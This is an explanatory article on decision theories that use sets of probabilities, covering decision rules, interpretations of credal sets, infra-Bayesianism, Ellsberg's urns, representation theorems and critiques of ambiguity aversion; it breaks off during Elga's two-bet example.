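# Interpreting decision theories built on sets of probabilities, including infra-Bayesianism

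## Sets of probabilities, decision rules and what a set might stand for

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, an organisation or a machine) ought to choose when it does not know how its choices will turn out. The standard theory describes the agent's uncertainty with a single probability distribution. A family of alternatives, usually called imprecise probability, uses a set of distributions instead. Statisticians, philosophers, economists and engineers have all worked on such theories, and since 2020 a version called infra-Bayesianism has combined the idea with the theory of learning agents. People who agree on the mathematics still disagree about whether it is a set of opinions, guesses at one true distribution, betting prices, ways the world might behave, or something else.

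In the standard theory a probability is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how confident the agent is in a proposition. The numbers have to fit together. A certainty gets 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. On learning some evidence E, the agent moves to conditional probabilities, p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E), a step called conditioning. To value an option f, the agent multiplies what f pays in each possible state ω by the probability of that state and adds up the results:

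$$E_p(f) = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, f(\omega)$$

This is the option's expected value. It is also the option's expected utility when the payoffs measure how much the agent cares about the outcomes, as all payoffs below do. Precise Bayesianism is the view that a rational agent has one distribution, updates it by conditioning and picks the option with the highest expected utility. When the agent makes a sequence of choices, an option may be a whole policy, which is a plan for what to do after every possible observation ("bet on heads if the first toss lands heads, otherwise stay out").

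A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and closed means that it contains its own boundary. For one toss of a coin a distribution is just a number, the probability of heads, and a credal set is an interval of such numbers with its endpoints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) offers the picture of a committee: each distribution is the opinion of one fully decided member, and the committee as a whole stands for the agent. On learning something, each member conditions separately. An option now has a range of expected values, one per member, and the bottom of the range is its lower expectation:

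$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(f)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the credal set.

### Three rules for choosing

Choosing the option with the highest expected value settles every choice except ties when there is one distribution, but with a set of distributions it settles only the choices where the same option is best under all of them. Theorists have proposed several ways to decide the rest. For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads, p, lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Option A pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, B pays 10 on tails and nothing on heads, and C pays 4 for sure.

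| Option | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 0.5 | Value at p = 0.7 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Even mixture of A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

E-admissibility permits an option if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. A is best when p is 0.5 or more and B when p is 0.5 or less. C is never best, because at every p the better of A and B is worth at least 5. So the rule permits A and B.

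Maximality permits an option unless some single rival has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. At every value of p, A or B beats C, but neither beats it across the whole range. A is worth only 3 at p = 0.3, which is not enough to beat C, and B likewise does not beat C at the other end of the range. Maximality therefore permits all three options.

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation. That is C, with 4 against 3 and 3.

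Randomizing changes two of these results. Suppose the agent may toss a second coin, known to be fair and independent of the first, and use it to choose between A and B. Before either toss, this mixture has an expected value of 5 whatever p is. It beats C under every distribution, so maximality no longer permits C, and maximin picks the mixture.

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compared the rules on a similar coin, with the probability of heads between 28% and 70% and six options. Three options were E-admissible. Those three and a sure payment of 2.35 were maximal, and the sure payment was the only maximin choice. He also proved that once the agent has discarded any option that some other option matches or beats in every state and beats in at least one, every E-admissible option is maximal, and so is every maximin choice. A maximin choice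 need not be E-admissible, as C shows. Maximality and E-admissibility coincide when there are only two options or when the agent may randomize freely.

The rules also differ in how they respond to ignorance. As the set shrinks, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options or fewer. With a large set, they may leave the agent with many options and no advice on choosing among them. Maximin usually selects one option however little the agent knows. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, it would still select C over A and B. Troffaes takes this as a reason to prefer the other rules unless the agent is interested only in the most pessimistic solution, and he leaves the final choice to the decision maker's goals.

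### The argument from evidence

The best-known philosophical argument for giving up a single probability distribution is that belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it. For example, 0.75 may sound like a sensible degree of confidence that the world will have warmed by over four degrees by 2080, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why it should not be 0.75001. It is hard to imagine a finding in climate science that would favour one number over the other.

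The philosopher James M. Joyce illustrates the point with two coins. Someone has seen the first tossed a hundred times, with about half the tosses landing heads, and has never seen the second. A precise Bayesian with no reason to favour either side of the second coin gives heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases. For Joyce, that number reflects the balance of the evidence but not its weight, meaning how much evidence there is. A credal set can represent the difference, with {0.5} for the first coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second.

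Others reach a similar conclusion by different routes. Isaac Levi held that one person, like a committee, can be in unresolved conflict, so that her opinion is indeterminate rather than exact but unmeasured. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is a standard foundation for the field, wrote that where information is scarce, no amount of reasoning will reveal a uniquely reasonable course of action. Mark Kaplan went further than either and argued that precision is the wrong ideal, not merely one that people fail to reach, because an agent with an exact probability for everything is "not giving evidence its due". The motive has spread to applied work. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) is about estimating what further research would be worth to a decision maker. When no single distribution is defensible, the analyst starts from the set of distributions that current evidence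 supports.

One measure of how far the evidence is silent on a proposition is 1 minus the sum of the lowest probabilities that the set gives to the proposition and to its negation. For heads on the coin above, this is 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.4. For a single distribution, it is always 0. Franz Huber, who pointed this out, describes precise Bayesianism as the claim that no evidence is ever silent on anything.

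Precise Bayesians can reasonably reply to Joyce that the weight of evidence shows in how much a probability changes when new evidence arrives. Suppose an agent starts out treating every bias of a coin as equally likely. For a coin the agent has never seen tossed, a single head moves the probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. For a coin that has landed heads 50 times in 100, one more head moves it from 0.5 to about 0.505. A single distribution can therefore represent this difference in evidence, though this gives the agent no reason to prefer a bet on the familiar coin. Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports some exact degree of belief, and that people may fall short of it only because their computing power is limited.

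Using sets of probabilities also has problems. The width of an interval is a poor measure of how much evidence supports it. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other about a coin's bias supply plenty of evidence but leave the interval wide. And evidence too weak to single out 0.5 is unlikely to single out 0.3 and 0.7 as the exact limits. The defence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is pragmatic, holding that a model of belief should be as complicated as the job needs and no more. This is reasonable, but it gives up some of the original argument's force. Even without these problems, the argument is only about belief. All three decision rules start from the same interval, and Joyce's two-coin example gives no reason to prefer one rule over the others.

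### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism grew out of a different problem, in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns about an unknown environment by acting in it and collecting rewards. Most theorems about such agents assume that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the agent can consider. An agent smaller than the world around it cannot rely on this assumption, whose failure is called non-realizability. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to ensure that AI systems do what people want), and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, wanted guarantees that need only a weaker assumption, that the environment has some simple property the agent can find and exploit. They presented infra-Bayesianism in August 2020 in a series of online posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she had not read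 much about imprecise probability when she had the idea, and that the main novelty was connecting imprecise probability with reinforcement learning.

The theory keeps a Bayesian prior, an initial assignment of weights to hypotheses, but each hypothesis is itself a set of distributions. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0", for instance, is the set of all distributions that make this certain, whatever they imply about the other bits. If hypothesis $H_i$ has weight $w_i$, a policy π is worth

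$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{P \in H_i} E_{P,\pi}[u]$$

where u is the agent's utility: an ordinary average across hypotheses and a worst case inside each. Give weight one half to "heads has a chance between 0.3 and 0.7" and one half to "heads has a chance of exactly 0.8". Then A is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5, B is worth 2.5, and C is worth 4. Averaging the two hypotheses into a single interval, from 0.55 to 0.75, and taking the minimum there gives the same values, an equivalence that Kosoy notes in general. Diffractor and Vanessa call the imagined opponent who picks the worst case Murphy. The full theory attaches an extra number to each distribution, in objects called a-measures, so that plans survive new observations; *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats this term as what separates the theory from a direct use of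 Walley's and Levi's sets.

### Six readings of one interval

Suppose an agent writes down "0.3 to 0.7" for the coin. The evidential argument suggests that the interval is a state of belief. On Levi's version, she has no more precise opinion, and the interval would be a mistake if she did have one or if her evidence supported one. People can dispute what a state of belief is. It might be a psychological quantity, or whatever in a person plays a certain part in her decisions, assertions and inferences. Walley added that the interval may describe her beliefs about the coin incompletely.

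A statistician may mean something more ordinary by the interval. The coin has one correct chance of heads, say 0.42, which she does not know, and the interval contains the candidates. If the real chance is 0.75, the interval is wrong. Checking a decision against each candidate in turn is sensitivity analysis. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses a set of this kind, where each input has a true distribution of labels and the set contains the predictions that remain plausible after training. Option C also looks odder on this reading, because anyone who takes it knows that A or B has the higher expected value under the correct distribution, and takes C only because they cannot tell which.

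Walley interprets the set as a summary of the agent's dispositions to bet. As Troffaes explains it, the lower expectation of an option is the upper limit on what the agent will pay for it. She buys A at any price below 3, sells it at any price above 7, and does neither in between, whereas a precise Bayesian has one price at which she would either buy or sell. Maximality follows almost directly, because she strictly prefers one option to another when she would pay something to swap. She would pay nothing to swap C for A or A for C, so she strictly prefers neither. Jon Williamson objects that a person may turn down every bet that is not extremely favourable, and that her refusals do not show how confident she is.

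The interval might also represent an attitude to uncertainty. An agent could think heads exactly as likely as tails and still value each bet as if the odds were somewhat against her, because she dislikes depending on odds she cannot check. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes the mathematical property behind maximin as, intuitively, a way of making risk-averse decisions, and says economists use it for that reason. If the interval represents such an attitude, no fact about the coin could show it to be wrong.

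A set can also be meant as a claim about the world. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses sets to represent how the data-generating process varies between settings, so even a perfectly informed observer would need the whole set. The same might be true of a physical process whose frequency drifts between two bounds and never settles. On AXRP, Kosoy describes a hypothesis as "some property that you think the world might have". This is a looser claim about the world, which is true if the actual environment lies anywhere in the set, and the agent does not try to find out where.

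An engineer may use a set of probabilities as a design specification, like the load a bridge has to carry, without having any of this in mind. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes distributionally robust optimisation as one use of credal sets. In this method, a learning algorithm minimises its worst loss over all distributions within a distance ε of the observed data. The engineer doesn't have to believe that the true distribution lies within ε, so the sensible objection to a badly chosen ε is that it makes the system too fragile or too conservative.

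These readings can overlap. As its founders describe it, infra-Bayesianism has hypotheses that are claims about the world, a cautious way of valuing policies, and the sort of guarantees an engineer would ask for. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), an introduction the founders now recommend, describes it as both a theory of belief and a rule for decisions.

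### What the mathematics leaves open

It is a definition that the lower expectation of an option is the smallest of its expected values. One can decline to use the notion but cannot dispute it. From the definition follows a theorem, which *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) gives for finitely many states: the lower expectations of all options, taken together, fix the credal set uniquely,

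$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, p : E_p(f) \ge \underline{E}(f) \text{ for all } f \,\}.$$

The proof uses the fact that $\mathcal{M}$ is closed and convex, but nothing about what $\mathcal{M}$ stands for. The result holds equally if the set represents a person's opinions, a list of prices or an engineer's safety margin, so we cannot use the proof to choose between these readings.

The convexity condition shows how the reading of a set can still matter. Suppose a coin came from one of two machines, so that its chance of heads is exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.7. These two numbers give every option the same lower expectation as the full interval, and maximin and maximality both treat the pair and the interval alike. E-admissibility can treat them differently. Suppose the agent also has an option D that pays 5.5 for sure. At 0.3 and at 0.7, one of the bets has an expected value of 7, so D is not best. At 0.5,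 both bets have an expected value of 5, so D is best. E-admissibility therefore permits D if the set is the interval and forbids it if the set is the pair. On the unknown-chance reading, filling the gap between 0.3 and 0.7 adds values that the agent knows to be false. Levi, who took the set to represent a state of belief, argued that it should be convex.

A representation theorem proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if she were using a given formula, for instance by picking the option with the highest lower expectation over some set of probabilities. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved one in 1995 for agents who have no preference at all between some options. Such a theorem supplies a set that fits the agent's choices, but it leaves open whether the set describes her mind or is only a convenient way to summarize what she does. According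 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is some dispute about what such theorems establish.

The proofs do not depend on an interpretation of the set. To use the theory, however, someone has to decide which distributions go into the set, which rule to apply to it and what to do with it after an observation. A theorem that holds for any closed convex set does not settle these choices. If she bases them on a view about what the set is, then without that view she has no grounds for using the mathematics one way rather than another. She might instead base them on something else, such as a proof that an agent built in a certain way will perform well, in which case an interpretation could be unnecessary.

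## Ellsberg's urns and whether the set is a belief or an attitude

Joyce's two coins raise a problem about choice when someone has to bet on one of them. The economist Daniel Ellsberg posed this problem in 1961 using urns. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give a version with two urns of 100 balls, each ball either red or black. Urn A holds 50 balls of each colour. The subject knows nothing about the mix in urn B. One ball will be drawn from each urn, and the subject ranks four bets, on red or black from each urn. Each bet pays 100 if it wins. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A.

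No single probability fits this pattern. Let p be the subject's probability of red from B. She prefers red from A to red from B, so p is below 0.5. She also prefers black from A to black from B, so 1 − p is below 0.5 and p is above 0.5. Changing how much she values money does not help, because all four bets have the same two payoffs. A precise Bayesian therefore has to call the pattern irrational. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, thinks this strengthens the complaint about the weight of evidence, because even if a single distribution can reflect that weight, the weight makes no difference to which urn a precise Bayesian bets on.

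Economists call the uncertainty about urn B "ambiguity", or Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, and they call the preference for urn A ambiguity aversion. A credal set can accommodate this preference. If the probability of red from B lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on B has a minimum expected value of 40 and each bet on A is worth 50, so the maximin rule picks A for both colours. The set alone does not produce this preference, because other rules can be applied to it. Maximality and E-admissibility permit a bet on either urn, since B is better under some distributions and A under others.

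The pattern also rules out the idea that the interval arises only because the subject can't introspect her exact probability well. Katie Steele points out, in an argument reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the subject's rational choices would then be the best ones under that exact probability, but no probability makes the choices in this pattern best.

Many experiments have found a preference for the known urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as robust but by no means universal, and cites experiments by Binmore and colleagues (2012) and Voorhoeve and colleagues (2016) that suggest it is rarer than people usually suppose. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* reports a similar pattern in insurance, where experiments have found higher premiums when the probability of a loss is ambiguous, and actuaries in surveys start from the expected loss and then adjust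 the price upward.

Hill notes that people tend to bet on the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two. If they do so whichever colour they bet on, the maximin rule cannot describe them. The known urn gives each colour a probability of 0.1, so the rule would favour the unknown urn for every colour only if every distribution in the set gave each colour a probability above 0.1. The ten probabilities would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The maximin rule therefore describes only some people in some situations, and any argument for it as a rule of rationality has to rest on something other than how people bet.

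### What Gilboa and Schmeidler proved

In a 1989 paper, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler asked which preferences amount to applying the maximin rule to some set of probabilities. In their framework, an agent can mix two options. Whatever state occurs, a lottery with known odds then determines which one pays out.

Four of their axioms are familiar from the precise theory. The agent can rank any two options, and her rankings are transitive. If she prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse. If one option does at least as well as another in every state, it is at least as good overall. She prefers some option to another.

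The precise theory also has an independence axiom: if she prefers f to g, she must still prefer f to g after each is mixed in the same proportion with any third option h. Urn B shows why an ambiguity-averse agent violates it. Suppose she values bets on red and black from B at 40 each. Mixing the black bet half and half with black changes nothing, so she still values it at 40. Mixing the red bet half and half with black gives her an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn, which is worth 50, because the black bet hedges the red bet but cannot hedge itself. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weaken the axiom to certainty independence, which applies only when h pays the same in every state and so cannot hedge anything. They also argue that people find mixtures with a constant easier to picture, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences over them.

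Their remaining axiom is uncertainty aversion. If the agent is indifferent between two options, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, the even mixture of the bets on red and black from B is worth 50, while each bet alone is worth 40.

The theorem is that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed convex set $\mathcal{M}$ of probability distributions such that, for all options,

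$$f \succeq g \iff \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(u(f)) \;\ge\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(u(g)).$$

The symbol ≽ means "is at least as good as". The set is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof shows why the result is only about choosing *as if*. For each option, they find a sure payoff that the agent values equally. For red from B, this is 40. They then show that there is a distribution under which the option's expected value equals its sure payoff and no other option's expected value falls below its own. For red from B, this distribution gives red a probability of 0.4, and for black from B, it gives red 0.6. Weighted averages of the two fill in the interval between them. The proof requires only that the agent be indifferent between the bet on red and 40, so she need never have thought of 0.4 as the probability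 of anything.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest two interpretations of their theorem, and the proof is the same for both. In the first, the subject knows too little about urn B to form a single prior, so she considers a set of priors and, being averse to uncertainty, judges each bet by the prior that is worst for it. The set then represents her beliefs, and taking the minimum represents her attitude to uncertainty. In the second, the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem, and the theorem supports the statistician Abraham Wald's 1950 proposal to minimize the greatest expected loss when no prior is available.

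### Different sets behind the same bets

A common objection to the maximin rule is that it leads to an absurd preference. Someone who knows nothing about urn B should let the probability of red range from 0 to 1, so under the rule a bet on red from B is worth nothing to her. She would then rather bet on black from an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones. An agent who minimizes over 0.4 to 0.6 avoids this preference, but Hill asks why she uses the narrower range. She may have more information, or be inclined to believe that the mix is roughly even. Or she may think that the mix could be almost anything, but be more willing to bear the uncertainty than someone who uses the full range.

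The numbers show how little her bets can settle this. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule, which takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected values. Suppose an agent believes only that the probability of red is between 0.2 and 0.8, and gives the worst case a weight of 2/3 and the best case 1/3. She considers a bet that pays a on red and b on black, where a is at least b. The bet is worth b + 0.2(a − b) at worst and b + 0.8(a − b) at best, so her value for it is

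$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,[\,b + 0.2(a-b)\,] + \tfrac{1}{3}\,[\,b + 0.8(a-b)\,] = b + 0.4(a-b).$$

This is also the bet's lowest expected value when the probability of red runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The same calculation works with the colours exchanged, so the two agents value every bet on the colour of the ball identically. So does an agent who is completely ignorant of the mix and only mildly pessimistic:

| Range for red | Weight on worst case | Weight on best case | Value of 100 on red | Value of 100 on black |
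|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 to 1 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 40 | 40 |

All three agents satisfy the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms for these bets, and the theorem gives each of them the range 0.4 to 0.6. The set is unique only if we assume that the agent judges each bet by its worst case. If she instead uses a weighted average of the worst and best cases, the theorem still supplies a set that fits her choices, but it is not the set that represents her beliefs.

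Bets on more than two colours can sometimes show that an agent is not simply minimizing over a set. Suppose an urn holds red, black and white balls in completely unknown proportions. An agent who weights the worst case 2/3 and the best case 1/3 values a bet of 100 on red at 33.3, and likewise a bet on black. An even mixture of the two bets pays 50 on red or black and nothing on white. Its expected value is 50 at best and 0 at worst, so she values it at 16.7. This violates uncertainty aversion, so she is not minimizing over any set. But when the set is symmetric about a central distribution, as the intervals above are, giving the worst case more than half the weight is equivalent to minimizing over a smaller set of the same shape, however many colours there are.

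Comparing two people does not settle whether the set is a belief or an attitude either. On a definition that Hill describes as widely accepted, Ann is more uncertainty averse than Bob if, whenever she finds a bet at least as good as some sure amount, so does he. If both use the maximin rule and have the same utility function, this holds exactly when Ann's set contains Bob's. The definition depends only on choices, so Ann counts as more averse even if her set is wider just because she has seen less evidence. The theorem therefore does not justify the inference, common among economists, that the set partly reflects a taste for or against uncertainty. Nor does it justify reading the set as pure belief.

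This matters in practice when one group supplies the facts and another the values, as with climate scientists and the public. Suppose a panel of experts believes that the probability of a good outcome lies between 0.2 and 0.8, but the range inferred from its choices is 0.4 to 0.6. A minister who wants to plan for the worst would use 0.4, even though the experts believe it could be as low as 0.2, unknowingly adopting their tolerance of uncertainty.

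### Attempts to separate belief from attitude

Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proposed in 2004 to identify the preferences that hedging cannot reverse. The agent above prefers 45 for sure to a bet of 100 on red from B, which she values at 40. Her preference reverses if each option is mixed half and half with a bet of 100 on black from B, because the two bets together are worth 50 and the sure payment mixed with black is worth only 42.5. A sure payment beats the bet on red in every such mixture only if it is at least 60. The preferences that survive all mixtures are those that hold for every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6. Ghirardato and colleagues take this set of probabilities to be the ambiguity the agent perceives, and treat the rest of her behaviour as attitude.

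In the urn example, however, the agent who believes 0.2 to 0.8 has the same preferences over every mixture, so the test gives 0.4 to 0.6 for her as well. To use the test this way, one has to assume that perceived ambiguity is simply whatever such preferences reveal. Hill also doubts that Hurwicz's rule can separate belief from attitude, because the set and the weights depend on each other and fixing both requires controversial assumptions.

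Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji took a different approach in 2005. Their agent has a second probability distribution, μ, over the first-order distributions p, and values an option by

$$V(f) = \sum_{p} \mu(p)\, \varphi\big(E_p(f)\big).$$

Here μ represents belief and the shape of the function φ represents attitude. Suppose she thinks the chance of red is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and let φ be the square root. A bet that pays 100 on red has an expected value of 20 or 80. The average of √20 and √80 is about 6.71, which is the square root of 45, so she values the bet at 45. She values a bet on urn A at 50, because its expected value is 50 in either case. If φ were a straight line, she would value both bets at 50, so her preference for A comes entirely from the curve in φ.

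This separation is cleaner, but it has drawbacks. To find μ from her choices, we need to see how she bets on which distribution is correct. We can settle such a bet about an urn by opening it and counting, but nobody could settle a bet on which distribution correctly describes the climate in 2080. The model also requires an exact distribution μ, so the question of why it should be 0.75 and not 0.75001 arises again at the second level. Hill further objects that the argument from the urns began with the evidence, which is a matter of belief. In this model, μ captures everything relevant about belief, yet φ, an attitude, accounts for the apparent effect of weak evidence.

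In 2010 Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler modelled an agent with two preference relations. An agent is objectively rational in preferring f to g if she can convince others that she is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. Objective preferences follow a unanimity rule, under which f is at least as good as g if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in the set. This rule may leave some options unranked. Subjective preferences rank all options by applying the maximin rule to the same set.

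The extra relation distinguishes the two agents in the urn example, but only by what they can justify, since their choices are the same. Both would take 65 for sure over a bet that pays 100 on red. The agent who believes the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6 can justify this to anybody, because the bet is worth at most 60. The agent who believes it is between 0.2 and 0.8 cannot, because the bet might be worth 80. The theory also has to assume that an agent will take a sure payment unless she can show that the bet is at least as good. The second agent violates this assumption, because she prefers the bet to 39 for sure even though, on her beliefs, it might be worth only 20.

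Hill's own proposal has a nested family of sets, using wider sets when the stakes are higher. The family represents belief, and the rule that matches sets to stakes represents attitude. An agent might use probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 for a bet of 100 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for a bet of a million. This makes a testable prediction that changing only the size of the prize can change how an agent ranks two urns, which never happens under the maximin rule with a fixed set. The proposal assumes that higher stakes require more confidence but don't change the agent's beliefs.

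An experimenter could also control the information. Suppose she tells a subject that an urn of 100 balls holds between 20 and 80 red ones, and the subject bets as if minimizing expected utility over probabilities of red from 0.4 to 0.6. The narrower range may reflect the subject's attitude, but it may also reflect a belief, reasonable or not, that an even mix is more likely than a lopsided one.

### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

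Everyone discussed so far treats the preference for urn A as one a rational person might have, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) deny this in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. Their main argument is that the preference looks sensible only while the agent makes a single choice and learns nothing along the way.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a draft of the same paper, illustrate this with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. With every split of the 80 allowed, the bets have these lower expectations:

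| Bet pays 10 on | Lower expectation |
|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 |

The agent prefers black to red, but "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Suppose she can pay a small fee to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow and, if it is not, bets on black or red. If she doesn't pay, her best plan is to bet on black, but if she pays, it is to bet on red, because that gives her "red or yellow", which wins with a known probability of 2/3. If she is dynamically consistent, meaning that after an observation she still wants to do what she had planned to do in that case, she carries out her plan. So once she knows that the ball is not yellow, she faces the same two bets with the same information whether or not she paid, yet she chooses differently because of a fee she can no longer get back.

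A defender can reply that she chooses red because of what she would have won had the ball been yellow, not because of the fee, and that sticking to red is the only way to carry out a plan with known odds. This policy is coherent, though it requires her to care about something that did not happen. Infra-Bayesianism's a-measures, which include a number for value obtained elsewhere, allow for such considerations. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would still object, since they argue that beliefs in economics change only in response to facts, and that a "belief" that favours black or red depending on an old fee is not what economists mean by the word. They add that agents who give up dynamic consistency do no better, since such agents may choose dominated options or refuse free information. They exempt theories that leave some options unranked, so their critique does not apply to maximality.

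They also explain the Ellsberg choices without ambiguity aversion. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet may have fixed the odds, so it is wise to prefer bets that nobody can rig. People keep this habit in laboratories where nobody is rigging anything. Suppose the subject thinks there is 1 chance in 5 that someone will fill urn B entirely with the colour she bets against, and that otherwise the mix will be even. Her chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 whichever colour she picks. She is a precise Bayesian, but she bets on urn B in the same way as the three agents in the earlier table.

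One could test for suspicion by letting subjects choose a colour after an independent person has sealed the urn. A sensible person who worried only about rigging should then stop caring which urn she bets on. However, Al-Najjar and Weinstein claim that people misapply the habit of suspicion, so subjects might still prefer urn A even if that claim is right. Their account is plausible for many subjects, but it does not show that someone is making a mistake if she understands that the odds are fixed and still prefers urn A because she knows more about it.

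*Economics and Philosophy* devoted a special issue to the dispute. Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued there that it is not always rational to satisfy the Bayesian axioms, and Hill cites them for the view that taking account of evidence can outweigh the difficulties with choices over time. Hosni (2012), in *Towards a Bayesian Theory of Second-Order Uncertainty*, quotes Gilboa's reason, which is that calling a probability subjective gives nobody a reason to choose it over another. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) granted part of this in *Rejoinder*, writing that the Bayesian method does not answer what makes beliefs reasonable, though they had never claimed that it did. The remaining disagreement is about whether a theory should allow choices like those in the fee example in order to answer that question.

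### What choices can reveal

Behaviourists about decision theory hold that beliefs and preferences are just patterns of choice. Mentalists hold that they are states of mind that cause choices and can explain them. If all the urn B agent's choices fit both a belief of 0.4 to 0.6 and a belief of 0.2 to 0.8, a behaviourist thinks the question of which she really believes is empty. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective probability, defined probability by betting odds in this spirit. According to Hill, many economists likewise take an agent's set to be the one that the representation theorem gives, and don't ask what is in her mind.

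Joyce objects that we cannot tell when behaviour reveals what a person wants without appealing to other facts about her mind. For example, the suspicious subject and the ambiguity-averse subject bet alike, but telling the suspicious subject that the urn is sealed would change her bets, and we need to know what she thinks to predict this. A behaviourist can fairly reply that her disposition to respond to such news is also part of her behaviour, but "behaviour" then includes a great many choices that nobody will ever observe. The theorem already depends on such choices, since its axioms require a ranking of every possible option.

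Joyce's other objection is more damaging here. He argues that behaviourism cannot make sense of explaining a choice by the reasons for it. The argument that the Ellsberg choices are rational was that the subject knows less about urn B, and that this is a reason to avoid it. If the set only summarizes her choices, it cannot supply that reason. Saying that she avoids urn B because her set for it is wide would only restate that she avoids it. Critics could similarly complain that an infradistribution (infra-Bayesianism's generalization of a credal set) merely rationalizes behaviour. Anyone who defends the choices as rational therefore has to be a mentalist about the set, and has to support that view with something besides the theorem, such as the subject's evidence or what she says about it.

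New evidence can separate agents whose present bets are identical. Suppose a witness reports that the ball from urn B is red, and is four times as likely to report red when the ball is red as when it is black. Conditioning each distribution separately moves the range 0.4 to 0.6 to about 0.73 to 0.86, and the agent who minimizes over it values a bet of 100 on red at about 73. The range 0.2 to 0.8 moves to 0.5 to 0.94, and the agent who gives the worst case a weight of 2/3 values the bet at about 65. Their bets now differ, so even a behaviourist can tell them apart. The comparison works only if both agents condition in this way and each keeps the same weight on the worst case afterwards. One of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaints about these models was that they lack a useful account of updating.

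## Two bets on one proposition and whether refusing both can be rational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's fee example depended on an agent who learns something between one choice and the next. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) raises a problem for sets of probabilities that arises even when the agent learns nothing between choices. His example uses two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent decides whether to take bet A and, immediately afterwards, whether to take bet B. She knows in advance that she will be offered both, her opinion about H doesn't change, and she values every extra dollar equally.

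If she accepts both bets, she gains $5 for certain. She may do better with only one of them, since someone nearly sure of H would rather have B alone. Whether or not H is true, refusing both leaves her $5 worse off than accepting both. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this position accepts at least one bet.

A precise Bayesian always does. If her probability for H is p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p and bet B is worth 25p − 10. She accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, and every p meets at least one of these conditions. Now suppose that her credal set puts p anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7:

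| Plan | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 0.5 | Value at p = 0.7 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept A only | 7.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Accept B only | −2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

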